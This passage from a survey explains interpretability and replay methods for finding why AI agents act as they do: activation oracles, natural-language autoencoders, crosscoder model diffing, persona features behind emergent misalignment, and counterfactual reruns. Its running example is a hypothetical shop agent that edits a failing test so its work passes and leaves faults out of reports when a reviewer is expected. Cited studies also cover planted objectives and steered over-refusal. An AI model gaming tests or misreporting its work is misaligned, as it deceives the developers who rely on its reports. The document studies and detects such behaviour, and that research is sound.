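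Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested whether oracles could answer questions far from their training. Oracles with narrow training often could, and each additional kind of training data improved the results. In one example, a model was trained to play Taboo, where it must lead the user to a secret word without saying it. An oracle given the model's activations named the aim of the game and the secret word, "tree".

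However, an oracle may get such an answer without finding a goal. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this problem text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text alone. If a Taboo player has just mentioned leaves and branches, an oracle that reconstructs those hints can guess "tree" like any other player. For the shop's agent, an oracle might reconstruct the failed test and the edit, then reply that the agent wanted the tests to pass. That reply would look like independent evidence but would be no better than a guess from someone reading the transcript.

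The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording the question moved scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. Asked about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They used a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers and tokens at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better task that needs no labels.

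### Natural-language autoencoders

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation without needing a question or a correct answer to learn from. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser writes a description of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, train the pair as follows:

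1. Run ordinary text through the model under study and save the activation *h* from one layer, usually somewhat past the middle.
2. Insert *h* into the verbaliser, a copy of the model, which writes a description *z* of fewer than 500 tokens.
3. Give *z* to the reconstructor, a copy of the model that stops at the same layer. It produces a new activation *ĥ*.
4. Measure the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.
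5. Repeat with many more activations.

The researchers score the result by the fraction of variance explained, which compares the average error with the error from always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − (error of the autoencoder ÷ error of the average guess)

An average error of 0.15 against 0.50 for the average guess would give 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. A perfect copy scores 1.

Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by having Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. They train both halves on these summaries, which usually brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8. The verbaliser first learns to imitate one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces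 unknown biases.

They also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation at the end of the line. "Mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes, although the edit worked only about half the time and sometimes produced garbled lines.

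The edit may just have made the model more likely to say "mouse", but another of the researchers' experiments is harder to explain this way. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and made the corresponding change to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit had not replaced "even" with "odd". This is fairly good evidence that the description had captured something like a belief about the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

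The method takes too much compute to use on everything. For Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights, raising the score from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Each activation also needs a description of about 500 tokens, so describing one layer at every token of a 200,000-token run would produce 100 million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so an investigator has to choose which parts of a long run to examine.

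### Why a false description can reconstruct well

The training rewards descriptions for helping the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. The two models could develop a private code in which, for example, "king" stands for a failed test. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstruction score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a code in the finished system by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information the reconstructor used was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

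A false statement in plain English can also help the reconstructor. In one test, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description wrongly claimed that it mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Because the name is associated with Korean royal history, it may still produce a better copy than a true but vague statement. Deleting false claims from descriptions harmed the reconstruction more when the claims were related to the text than when they were unrelated.

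The verbaliser can also add details that the activation doesn't contain. Because it is a language model, it could recognise a coding task with a failed test and supply a motive that would be plausible in that situation. If the motive barely affects the reconstruction, training will do little to remove it.

A description could also earn a high score but leave out something important, such as a goal. A score of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and even a small part of an activation can matter a great deal. In a different model and by a different measure, the J-space accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in activations but largely determined what the model could report.

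Better reconstruction generally went with more informative descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with tasks whose answers they knew, such as inferring a user's occupation, and performance improved during training. Some gains were small, such as the improvement from 83 to 86 per cent by the system for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification tasks.

### What is known about invented details

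Investigators can check a description's claims about the text, because they have the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to extract such claims and judge whether they were true. Invented details were common, and the rate stayed about the same throughout training. The errors followed some patterns:

- Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations.
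- Most false claims were at least loosely related to the text.
- A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens.
- Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to settle individual cases.

The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and give little weight to a detail that appears once. For the shop's agent, "a failing test" would be worth following up if it appeared in eight of ten neighbouring descriptions, but a single mention of a lenient reviewer would need other evidence first.

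These patterns may not hold for claims about the model's own beliefs and aims. Such claims can't be checked against a text, and they could be repeated because the verbaliser produces the same plausible guess each time. A repeated claim from a natural-language autoencoder is still somewhat better evidence than the same claim from an oracle, because the autoencoder isn't asked a question that could suggest the answer.

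### What could go in a thought log

An entry in Chalmers's thought log needs both a statement and an attitude toward it. The table uses invented readings to show what each method might contribute to an entry for the moment before the delivery edit.

| Method | Possible reading | What it adds to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Test gaming: 0.60, above the threshold | One concept, chosen in advance |
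| Sparse autoencoder | Failing tests: 3.1; outdated comments: 0.8 | Several concepts and their strengths |
| Logit or Jacobian lens | "test", "bug", "expected" | Concepts that match single words |
| Activation oracle | Asked whether the assistant believes the test is wrong: "Yes" | An attitude to a statement, both supplied by the question |
| Natural-language autoencoder | "The assistant expects the developer to accept the work once the tests pass" | A statement, and sometimes an attitude to it |

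A probe can also detect a whole statement if its training examples differ only in that statement. The Othello probes detected statements about each square this way. Researchers still lack reliable labels for training probes to detect attitudes.

Without such labels, only the last two methods can produce a word such as "expects" or "wants", and that word is the hardest part of the entry to verify. "The agent expects acceptance" and "the agent wants acceptance" share a theme and might score almost equally well on reconstruction, but only the second attributes a goal to the agent. The log could record the statement and the attitude ("expects" or "wants"), and mark the attitude as unconfirmed.

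All of these readings also describe a state at one point, so they don't show how a belief about the test led to the edit. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes to partly address this with a natural-language transcoder, which would describe how a group of layers changes the activations that enter it. If it worked, it could help with the reason and mechanism entries that Chalmers wanted, but its descriptions would have to pass the same checks for invented details.

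## How can two agents, or two versions of one agent, be compared?

Methods that describe activations in words can produce thousands of readings from one model, most of them about ordinary things such as grammar or file names. Comparing two agents or versions narrows the search. If the shop's agent began editing tests only after an update, the cause is probably something the update changed, so an investigator can set aside whatever the two versions have in common.

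### The same tasks, two models

The easiest comparison uses only transcripts, so the shop's developer could do it herself. She would give both versions the same tasks in the same harness, run each task several times, and read the runs where the versions behaved differently.

Transluce used Docent in this way to investigate why GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work by typing commands. The newer model scored 6.5 percentage points lower, even though both used the same harness. Transluce first ran a database query to find tasks where one model did worse than the other. A language model then compared a failed run with a successful run of the same task and listed the main differences. According to 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a short profile of the organisation, the newer model ran out of time in 49 per cent of runs and the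 older one in 29 per cent. The benchmark's instructions did not mention a time limit.

Transluce concluded that time-outs, not weaker ability, had caused the newer model's lower score. The score alone would also have been consistent with a loss of ability, or even deliberate underperformance. Suppose the older model solved 40 per cent of the tasks and the newer one 33.5 per cent, with every time-out counted as a failure. Of the runs that finished, the older model would have solved 40 out of every 71, or 56 per cent, and the newer one 33.5 out of every 51, or 66 per cent. The newer model still might not be better, because the runs it finished may have been the easier ones. Running both models again with a longer time limit would be a more direct check.

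Comparing transcripts can reveal only the differences that the chosen tasks bring out. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, point out that behavioural tests require someone to know what to look for. Their example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. They suggest that comparing the model's internals could have revealed the change before release, but they did not test this.

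### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

Comparing the internals of two models is called model diffing, after the "diff" that shows a programmer which lines of a program have changed. GreaterWrong's *Model Diffing* traces the phrase to a post about interpretability researcher Chris Olah's views, and credits Anthropic's interpretability team with popularizing it. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pre-training, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model.

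The simplest method is to run the same text through both versions and subtract:

*δ* = *h*_new − *h*_old

If the activations at some token are (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) in the old version and (0.2, 0.5, 0.4) in the new one, then the difference *δ* is (0, 0, 0.3). Subtracting them works when one model is derived from the other, because each number then has roughly the same role in both.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known quirk or flaw. Some treated false facts about baking as true, some gave bad financial or medical advice, some played Taboo, and one showed a preference for cats. The researchers took 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and averaged *δ* over all of them at a middle layer, separately for each of the first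 five tokens.

They then turned the averages into words in two ways. First, they inserted each average into a prompt that leads the model to name the word the average most resembles. Second, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding each average to its activations while it wrote. When they asked the steered model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began, "Triple the risk to make returns?"

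An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out the subject of each model's training. It could also send five prompts to the old and new versions. It identified the general subject for 91 per cent of the model organisms, while an agent that could only chat with the two versions, using 50 prompts, did so for 39 per cent. Both agents were less successful at identifying details, with the first scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30 per cent of the models and the chat-only agent for 1 per cent.

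The method works well partly because the training was narrow. Every example concerned the same subject, so a model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the relevant part of the activations with the old version's values. The fine-tuned models then became worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

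More varied training removed most of the traces. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened them significantly, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. The researchers also examined the much broader training that produces a chat assistant, and found little or no trace. The 91 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to commercial agents. If the shop's agent learned to seek approval during reinforcement learning on thousands of unrelated tasks, an average over web text would probably not reveal it.

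### One dictionary for two models

An average difference is also a single pattern, although training can change many things at once. A crosscoder separates the changes into features. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, with one shared dictionary and a separate decoder for each model:

*ĥ*_old = *f*₁*d*₁,old + *f*₂*d*₂,old + … + *b*_old

*ĥ*_new = *f*₁*d*₁,new + *f*₂*d*₂,new + … + *b*_new

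The strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on are the same in both lines, and the encoder calculates them from the two models' activations together. The patterns *d* differ. For each feature, the crosscoder learns one pattern to add to its copy of the old model's activations and another for the new model's. If only the new model uses a concept, the old model's pattern for it should shrink to nothing, because it does not help to copy anything. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two patterns:

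*R*ⱼ = ‖*d*ⱼ,new‖ ÷ (‖*d*ⱼ,old‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ,new‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, a value near 1 that only the new model has it, and a value near 0 that only the old model has it.

The original crosscoders kept the number of active features low by adding a penalty to the copying errors:

*L* = ‖*h*_old − *ĥ*_old‖² + ‖*h*_new − *ĥ*_new‖² + *λ* Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(‖*d*ⱼ,old‖ + ‖*d*ⱼ,new‖)

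*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this penalty can make a shared feature look new. Suppose both versions of the shop's agent have a feature for "failing test" that is three times as strong in the new version, and that *λ* is 0.1.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature's contribution to the activations | 0.04 | 0.12 |
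| Penalty for including all of it | 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0040 | 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.0120 |
| Error from leaving it out | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 0.12² = 0.0144 |
| Cheaper choice | Leave it out | Include it |

The old version's pattern shrinks to zero, so *R* is 1 and the feature appears unique to the new version. The researchers call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem is called latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). A crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two features, one for each model. The penalty for a shared feature, *λf*(‖*d*_old‖ + ‖*d*_new‖), equals the penalty for two separate features, *λf*‖*d*_old‖ + *λf*‖*d*_new‖, so it doesn't discourage the split. One feature then looks new, and the other looks as if training had removed it.

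Latent scaling is a check for both problems. It takes the new model's pattern for a feature and finds the multiple of it, *β*, that best fits each model's activations:

*β*_old = the value of *β* that minimises Σ ‖*β* *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ,new − *h*_old‖²

The same calculation with *h*_new gives *β*_new, and the ratio *ν* = *β*_old ÷ *β*_new measures how much of the feature the old model has. The ratio is near 0 for a feature that is really new and near 1 for a shared one. For the "failing test" feature it would be 0.04 ÷ 0.12, or about 0.33, so the old version has some of it. In practice, Minder and colleagues calculate one ratio from what the crosscoder failed to copy, which reveals shrinkage, and another from what it did copy, which reveals decoupling.

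BatchTopK, a different rule for limiting the number of features, avoids most of the trouble. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text, an average of *k* per token, and sets the rest to zero. Because it has no penalty on length, a weak pattern in the old model can survive. Splitting a concept into two features also uses two of the available places instead of one.

Minder and colleagues compared the pre-trained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The original kind of crosscoder listed 3,176 features as unique to the chat version, but most of them failed the latent-scaling test. With BatchTopK, most of the listed features were genuine, and they were easier to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Others responded to personal questions about the model or to different reasons for refusing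 a request.

Crosscoders still tend to learn shared features first, because a shared feature reduces the copying error for both models and takes only one place. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, therefore trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on *δ*. The autoencoder reproduced 88 per cent of the difference in the two models' next-word predictions, and the crosscoder reproduced 60 per cent. The part of *δ* that the crosscoder failed to copy also reproduced 60 per cent, so the crosscoder had missed a lot that affected behaviour. These results come from one pair of small models, but they are a good reason not to treat a crosscoder's list as complete.

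### Small changes

Narrow fine-tuning is hard for a crosscoder because the changes are small and rare, and common shared features take nearly all the available places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80 per cent of the dictionary for features that are not shared and add another term to the loss:

*L*_Δ = ‖*δ* − Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*d*ⱼ,new − *d*ⱼ,old)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so those features have to account for the difference between the models. To increase that difference, the researchers had each version answer 100,000 general prompts, then ran both versions on the answers.

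They tested the method on ten model organisms. For each one, they steered the model with the three features that had the most extreme values of *R*. In all ten cases, at least one of these features controlled the planted behaviour, while the next-best crosscoder succeeded in six. They also compared two identical copies of a Llama model to check whether the method would report differences that didn't exist. All the reserved features had values of *R* between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour consistently.

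Compared with simple subtraction, however, Delta-Crosscoder did about as well on three kinds of model organism and worse on the model with a preference for cats. It is more convenient because it produces a fixed set of features and examples and does not need an agent to question the model. All ten models came from the same families of narrowly trained models as in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where the traces were unusually strong. It is not yet known whether the method would find a small change within a large and varied training run.

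Some of the model organisms had learned from narrow sets of bad advice and become harmful in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Kassem and colleagues used Delta-Crosscoder to find a feature that controlled this behaviour. When they strengthened it in the models as they were before fine-tuning, those models also gave misaligned answers. Fine-tuning had apparently made the models use a feature they already had, rather than creating a new one.

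### Models with nothing in common

Subtracting one model's activations from another's doesn't work when the models have different architectures. The activations may contain different numbers of values, and even when the numbers match, the hundredth value in one model does not correspond to the hundredth in the other. A crosscoder can still compare the models because it has a separate decoder for each. The researcher first has to match up stretches of text, because the models may split the same text into different tokens.

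Jiralerspong and Bricken used a version that divides the dictionary in advance into features for the first model, features for the second, and shared features. A feature reserved for one model cannot contribute to the copy of the other. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Qwen would normally refuse to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the Qwen feature made it answer with something like propaganda, while weakening the feature produced a more truthful answer.

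Earlier research had led them to expect political features. In a second comparison, they found a feature they had not known to look for, which made OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model declined to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns.

This is good evidence that comparison can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test, but most features the crosscoder listed as exclusive to one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen and check its results by steering. The list also depends on chance. When they trained the crosscoder three times from different random starting points, the feature for Communist Party agreement appeared every time. The one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice, so an investigator who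 trained a single crosscoder could have missed it.

A feature can also be exclusive to one model even when the other model can represent the same concept. Llama, for example, can represent the Communist Party's positions. The claim is only that Llama has no directly corresponding pattern for agreement with them.

### A panel of reference models

Comparing a new model with one other model leaves it unclear which of the two is unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare it with a panel of four. They first train a shared dictionary, the atlas, on the panel and label its features. To add a new model, they keep the atlas fixed and fit only a decoder *D*, which predicts the new model's activations from the atlas features *z* that are active in the panel on the same text. They then train a small sparse autoencoder on whatever is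 left:

*r* = *h* − *Dz*

The features in *r* describe what the new model does that the panel does not account for.

Wu and Che tested this by planting three objectives in Mistral and Qwen models of about 7 billion weights: promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's theory that planets move in epicycles, and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They ranked the features in *r* by how much more active they were when a model was pursuing the objective than when answering ordinary questions. A feature for the planted objective ranked first on both models in every repetition. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a crosscoder that compared Mistral with Llama. The researchers did not run these alternatives on Qwen.

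Suppressing the six highest-ranked features reduced the share of relevant answers that expressed the objective from 100 per cent to zero. Some answers also became generic, so the intervention is more useful as a test than as a repair.

The ranking relied on prompts that the researchers already knew would bring out the objective. An investigator with those prompts could have noticed the dessert by reading the answers. The experiment therefore shows that the atlas can locate a known behaviour inside a model, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

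Whether a feature looks unusual also depends on the panel. Wu and Che found that the atlas reproduced Qwen's activations much less accurately than Mistral's, and traced part of the gap to features for justifying restrictions in the name of law and order. They caution that the four panel models all came from Western developers. If the panel had included models trained more like Qwen, those features might have looked normal.

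### The "toxic persona"

OpenAI's best-known use of model diffing started with a puzzling change in behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. To find out why bad advice about cars had this effect, the researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning:

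1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, which gave them 2.1 million features.
2. They ran both versions on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and calculated how much each feature's average strength had risen.
3. They took about 1,000 of the features that had risen most and steered the original model with each one.
4. They kept the 10 that had the strongest effect on misalignment, and read the texts that activated them.

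The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment represented what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. It was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined, and its activation sometimes rose before behavioural tests showed a problem. Some reasoning models they had rewarded for bad answers also wrote about playing a "bad boy" character, which is separate evidence for the same explanation.

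In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The models had probably learned such characters in pre-training, before they were fine-tuned on bad advice.

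The procedure needs a known behaviour, a way to grade it and prompts that elicit it. Without the steering in step 3, the researchers would have had about 1,000 candidates and no good way to choose among them. Dumas and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma in a similar way, but without looking for a particular behaviour, and could not interpret the features they got. They list several possible reasons, including the missing step and the larger difference between their two models.

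A persona is also not quite a goal, because the harmful answers it explains need not lead towards any one outcome, even though they cover many subjects. It may not explain the behaviour of the shop's agent either. Wang and colleagues found that models that had learned to reward hack on real coding tasks showed more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

### When a difference could be a goal

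If both versions of the shop's agent seek acceptance equally, subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. A crosscoder would put the relevant feature among the shared ones, and an atlas would treat it as normal if the whole panel had it. The model's developer could compare the agent with an older version, perhaps one from before reinforcement learning. The benefit of going back further is limited, because older versions have more harmless differences to sort through.

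Sorting the differences by size is not reliable. Dumas and colleagues suspect that some of the difference between two models' activations is noise with no effect on behaviour, and narrow fine-tuning can make small changes that have large effects. Steering is a better filter, but an investigator who steers with thousands of features still has to decide which behaviours to watch for.

Suppose that the comparison does find a feature that is stronger in the new version and active whenever a person is going to review the work. The feature may still represent only the coming review and not a goal of winning approval. To find out, the developer could compare both versions' reports on reviewed and unreviewed work, with a fault planted in each task. The table gives invented figures for how often the agent knows about the fault but leaves it out:

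| | A person will review the work | Nobody will review it |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 31% | 11% |

Omissions rise by 21 points when the agent expects a review and by 2 points when it does not. If the agent had become more careless, omissions should have risen by about the same amount in both cases. The pattern fits an agent that has learned to seek acceptance, but it also fits one that has learned to write shorter reports for people. The developer could distinguish these by checking which faults the reports leave out. An agent that writes less should leave out minor faults whether or not they are easy to spot, while one that seeks acceptance should mostly leave out faults that the reviewer is unlikely to notice.

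## How can one test what caused an action?

To test what caused an agent's action in a particular run, a developer can rerun the agent from a saved point with one thing changed, a method called counterfactual replay. Comparing two versions of an agent can show that they behave differently, but not what caused a particular action.

Most explanations of agent failures lack this kind of support. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that researchers commonly have a person or a language model read finished transcripts and name the cause. A reader can't tell from a transcript alone whether an event caused the failure or just came before it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark of failed runs on which the best method identified the responsible step about 14 per cent of the time.

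### A replay of the delivery-charge run

Suppose the shop's developer suspects that the old comment, "free delivery over £50", misled the agent. She could test this as follows:

1. Choose a saved point from before the decision. Here it is just after the tests fail and before the agent opens the program.
2. Restore everything the agent had at that point, including the model version, the text in view, the memory files and the shop's files.
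3. Change the comment to "free delivery at £50 or more", and nothing else.
4. Let the agent continue 100 times with the change and 100 times without it.
5. Count how often it edits the test in each set.

Suppose it edits the test in 62 of the unchanged runs and 8 of the changed ones. The difference is 54 points, and its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.056,

which gives a margin of about 11 points either way at 95 per cent confidence. The comment clearly matters.

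With only one run of each, chance could easily have misled her. If the comment had no effect and the agent edited the test in 62 per cent of runs either way, it would still edit the test in the run without the change but not in the run with it about 24 per cent of the time (0.62 × 0.38).

She also needs the unchanged reruns, because she picked the original run for its bad outcome and the agent might have done better on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, call these reruns a placebo. They gave 13 models the full record of failed runs in a simulated back office of an online retailer, and asked each model to choose one step and one replacement action. The score was

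success rate after the new action − success rate after the agent's original action.

The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, gained 51.3 points on 62 failures, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them reliably. The researchers had selected failures from which the agent rarely recovered on its own (3.5 per cent of the time on average), so the placebo had little effect on these scores. The placebo would matter much more for the shop's agent, which leaves the test alone in 38 of 100 ordinary runs.

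A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaced single steps, reran what followed, and turned a substantial fraction of failed runs into successes. But Canale and Soulis caution that the step changed by an effective repair need not be the earliest cause. For example, an order never to touch test files would probably stop the shop's agent from editing them, whatever its reason for doing so.

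Developers can change many things besides a file. Shah lists five options: draw the agent's next action again with nothing changed, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that edited the history in maths and logic problems. It kept a wrong claim word for word but changed whether the claim appeared to come from the model itself or from a user or tool. This raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

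Replays from several points can also show when the agent committed to an action. Resampling an early step also resamples everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which resampling still makes a clear difference. Suppose the shop's agent edits the test in 62 per cent of continuations that start before it opens the program, 65 per cent of those that start just after it reads the comment, and 99 per cent of those that start once it has written that it will change the test. The agent then commits in its reasoning between the second and third points. Shah has checked this rule only on artificial cases with known answers.

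### Restoring the agent's surroundings

If an agent can refund customers, 200 continuations could produce 200 refunds. Live tools also add differences unrelated to the experiment, since prices and search results may change between runs. Developers therefore reuse the results the tools returned the first time or replace the tools with simulations.

Frozen results work only while the agent makes the same calls as before. Once the comment has changed, the shop's agent may open a file it never opened in the original run, so it needs a working copy of the shop's software rather than a recording. People are harder to copy than software. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's earlier replies and then replays the user's recorded messages. This keeps the user's side constant, but the user may then be responding to something the model no longer said.

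The agent's history and the files also have to match. If the developer corrected the comment in the history but not in the program, the agent could open the file again and find the old wording. To measure the full effect of an event, she has to start before it happened or change both the history and the files.

Even an apparently perfect copy can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, restored each state five times, and ran a fixed script from it. When the random numbers started from the same point, the five copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed, and saving it removed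 every difference. The final scores never changed, and the experiment involved no language model, so it isn't known how much such errors affect real agents. The experiment does show that developers should compare restored copies with the original run and not only with each other.

Language models add their own randomness. Shah notes that the output of models on shared servers can vary even at temperature 0, so an exact repeat may be impossible. One can still compare rates if both sets of runs are done under the same conditions.

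Some tools let developers make such changes by hand. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, a tool for teams of agents that saves every agent's state before each message. A user can go back to a message, edit it and let the team continue, while a diagram tracks the branches. In a study with 14 participants, people mostly gave more detailed instructions, simplified the task or altered the agents' plan. The paper lists working out whether an edit had any effect as an open problem, and this is hard to tell when a user makes one edit and watches one continuation. An interactive debugger is a good way to come up with an explanation, which the developer can then test with repeated runs.

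### Thousands of experiments with CHIVE

Replay normally requires someone to think of what to change. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *Would This Change Your Answer?* with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that edits prompts instead of restoring long agent runs.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including "max", then adds "min". With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually said 2 to 9. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. Further edits narrowed down the cause:

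| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |

Names that suggest the limits of a range apparently caused Gemma's error. The surrounding script did not cause it, and an accurate comment helped only a little.

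CHIVE has four stages:

1. Sample. It runs the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30 per cent of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. Investigate. An agent based on the same model tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. It collects 30 new responses for each, and a separate model answers the fixed question about every response.
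4. Verify. A judge scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation, and CHIVE keeps those that score at least 8.

An investigation costs about $2. The researchers expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results as correct answers. They turn these results into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it changed it by 15 or less. They discard anything in between, which is sensible because the difference between two batches of 30 can have a standard error of about 13 points. The false claims are plausible because the investigator thought each of those edits was worth trying.

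### Do internal readings predict the result?

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three of the methods for putting activations into words. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some trials, Claude could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. If these tools reveal why a model took an action, they should help Claude predict which edits would have prevented it.

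None of them helped. The table gives AUROC scores (0.5 is chance) on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison.

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
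| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

The researchers got the same result on a second model, on a model that writes out its reasoning, and on the full set of 4,433 Gemma claims, including the vaguer ones they later filtered out. Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

They conclude that the tools usually describe both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the cause appeared explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3, or 0.6 per cent. Reading its descriptions of every token, rather than only the tokens Opus had chosen, raised this to just 1.2 per cent. Vaguer clues were common but mostly repeated what Opus could already see in the transcript.

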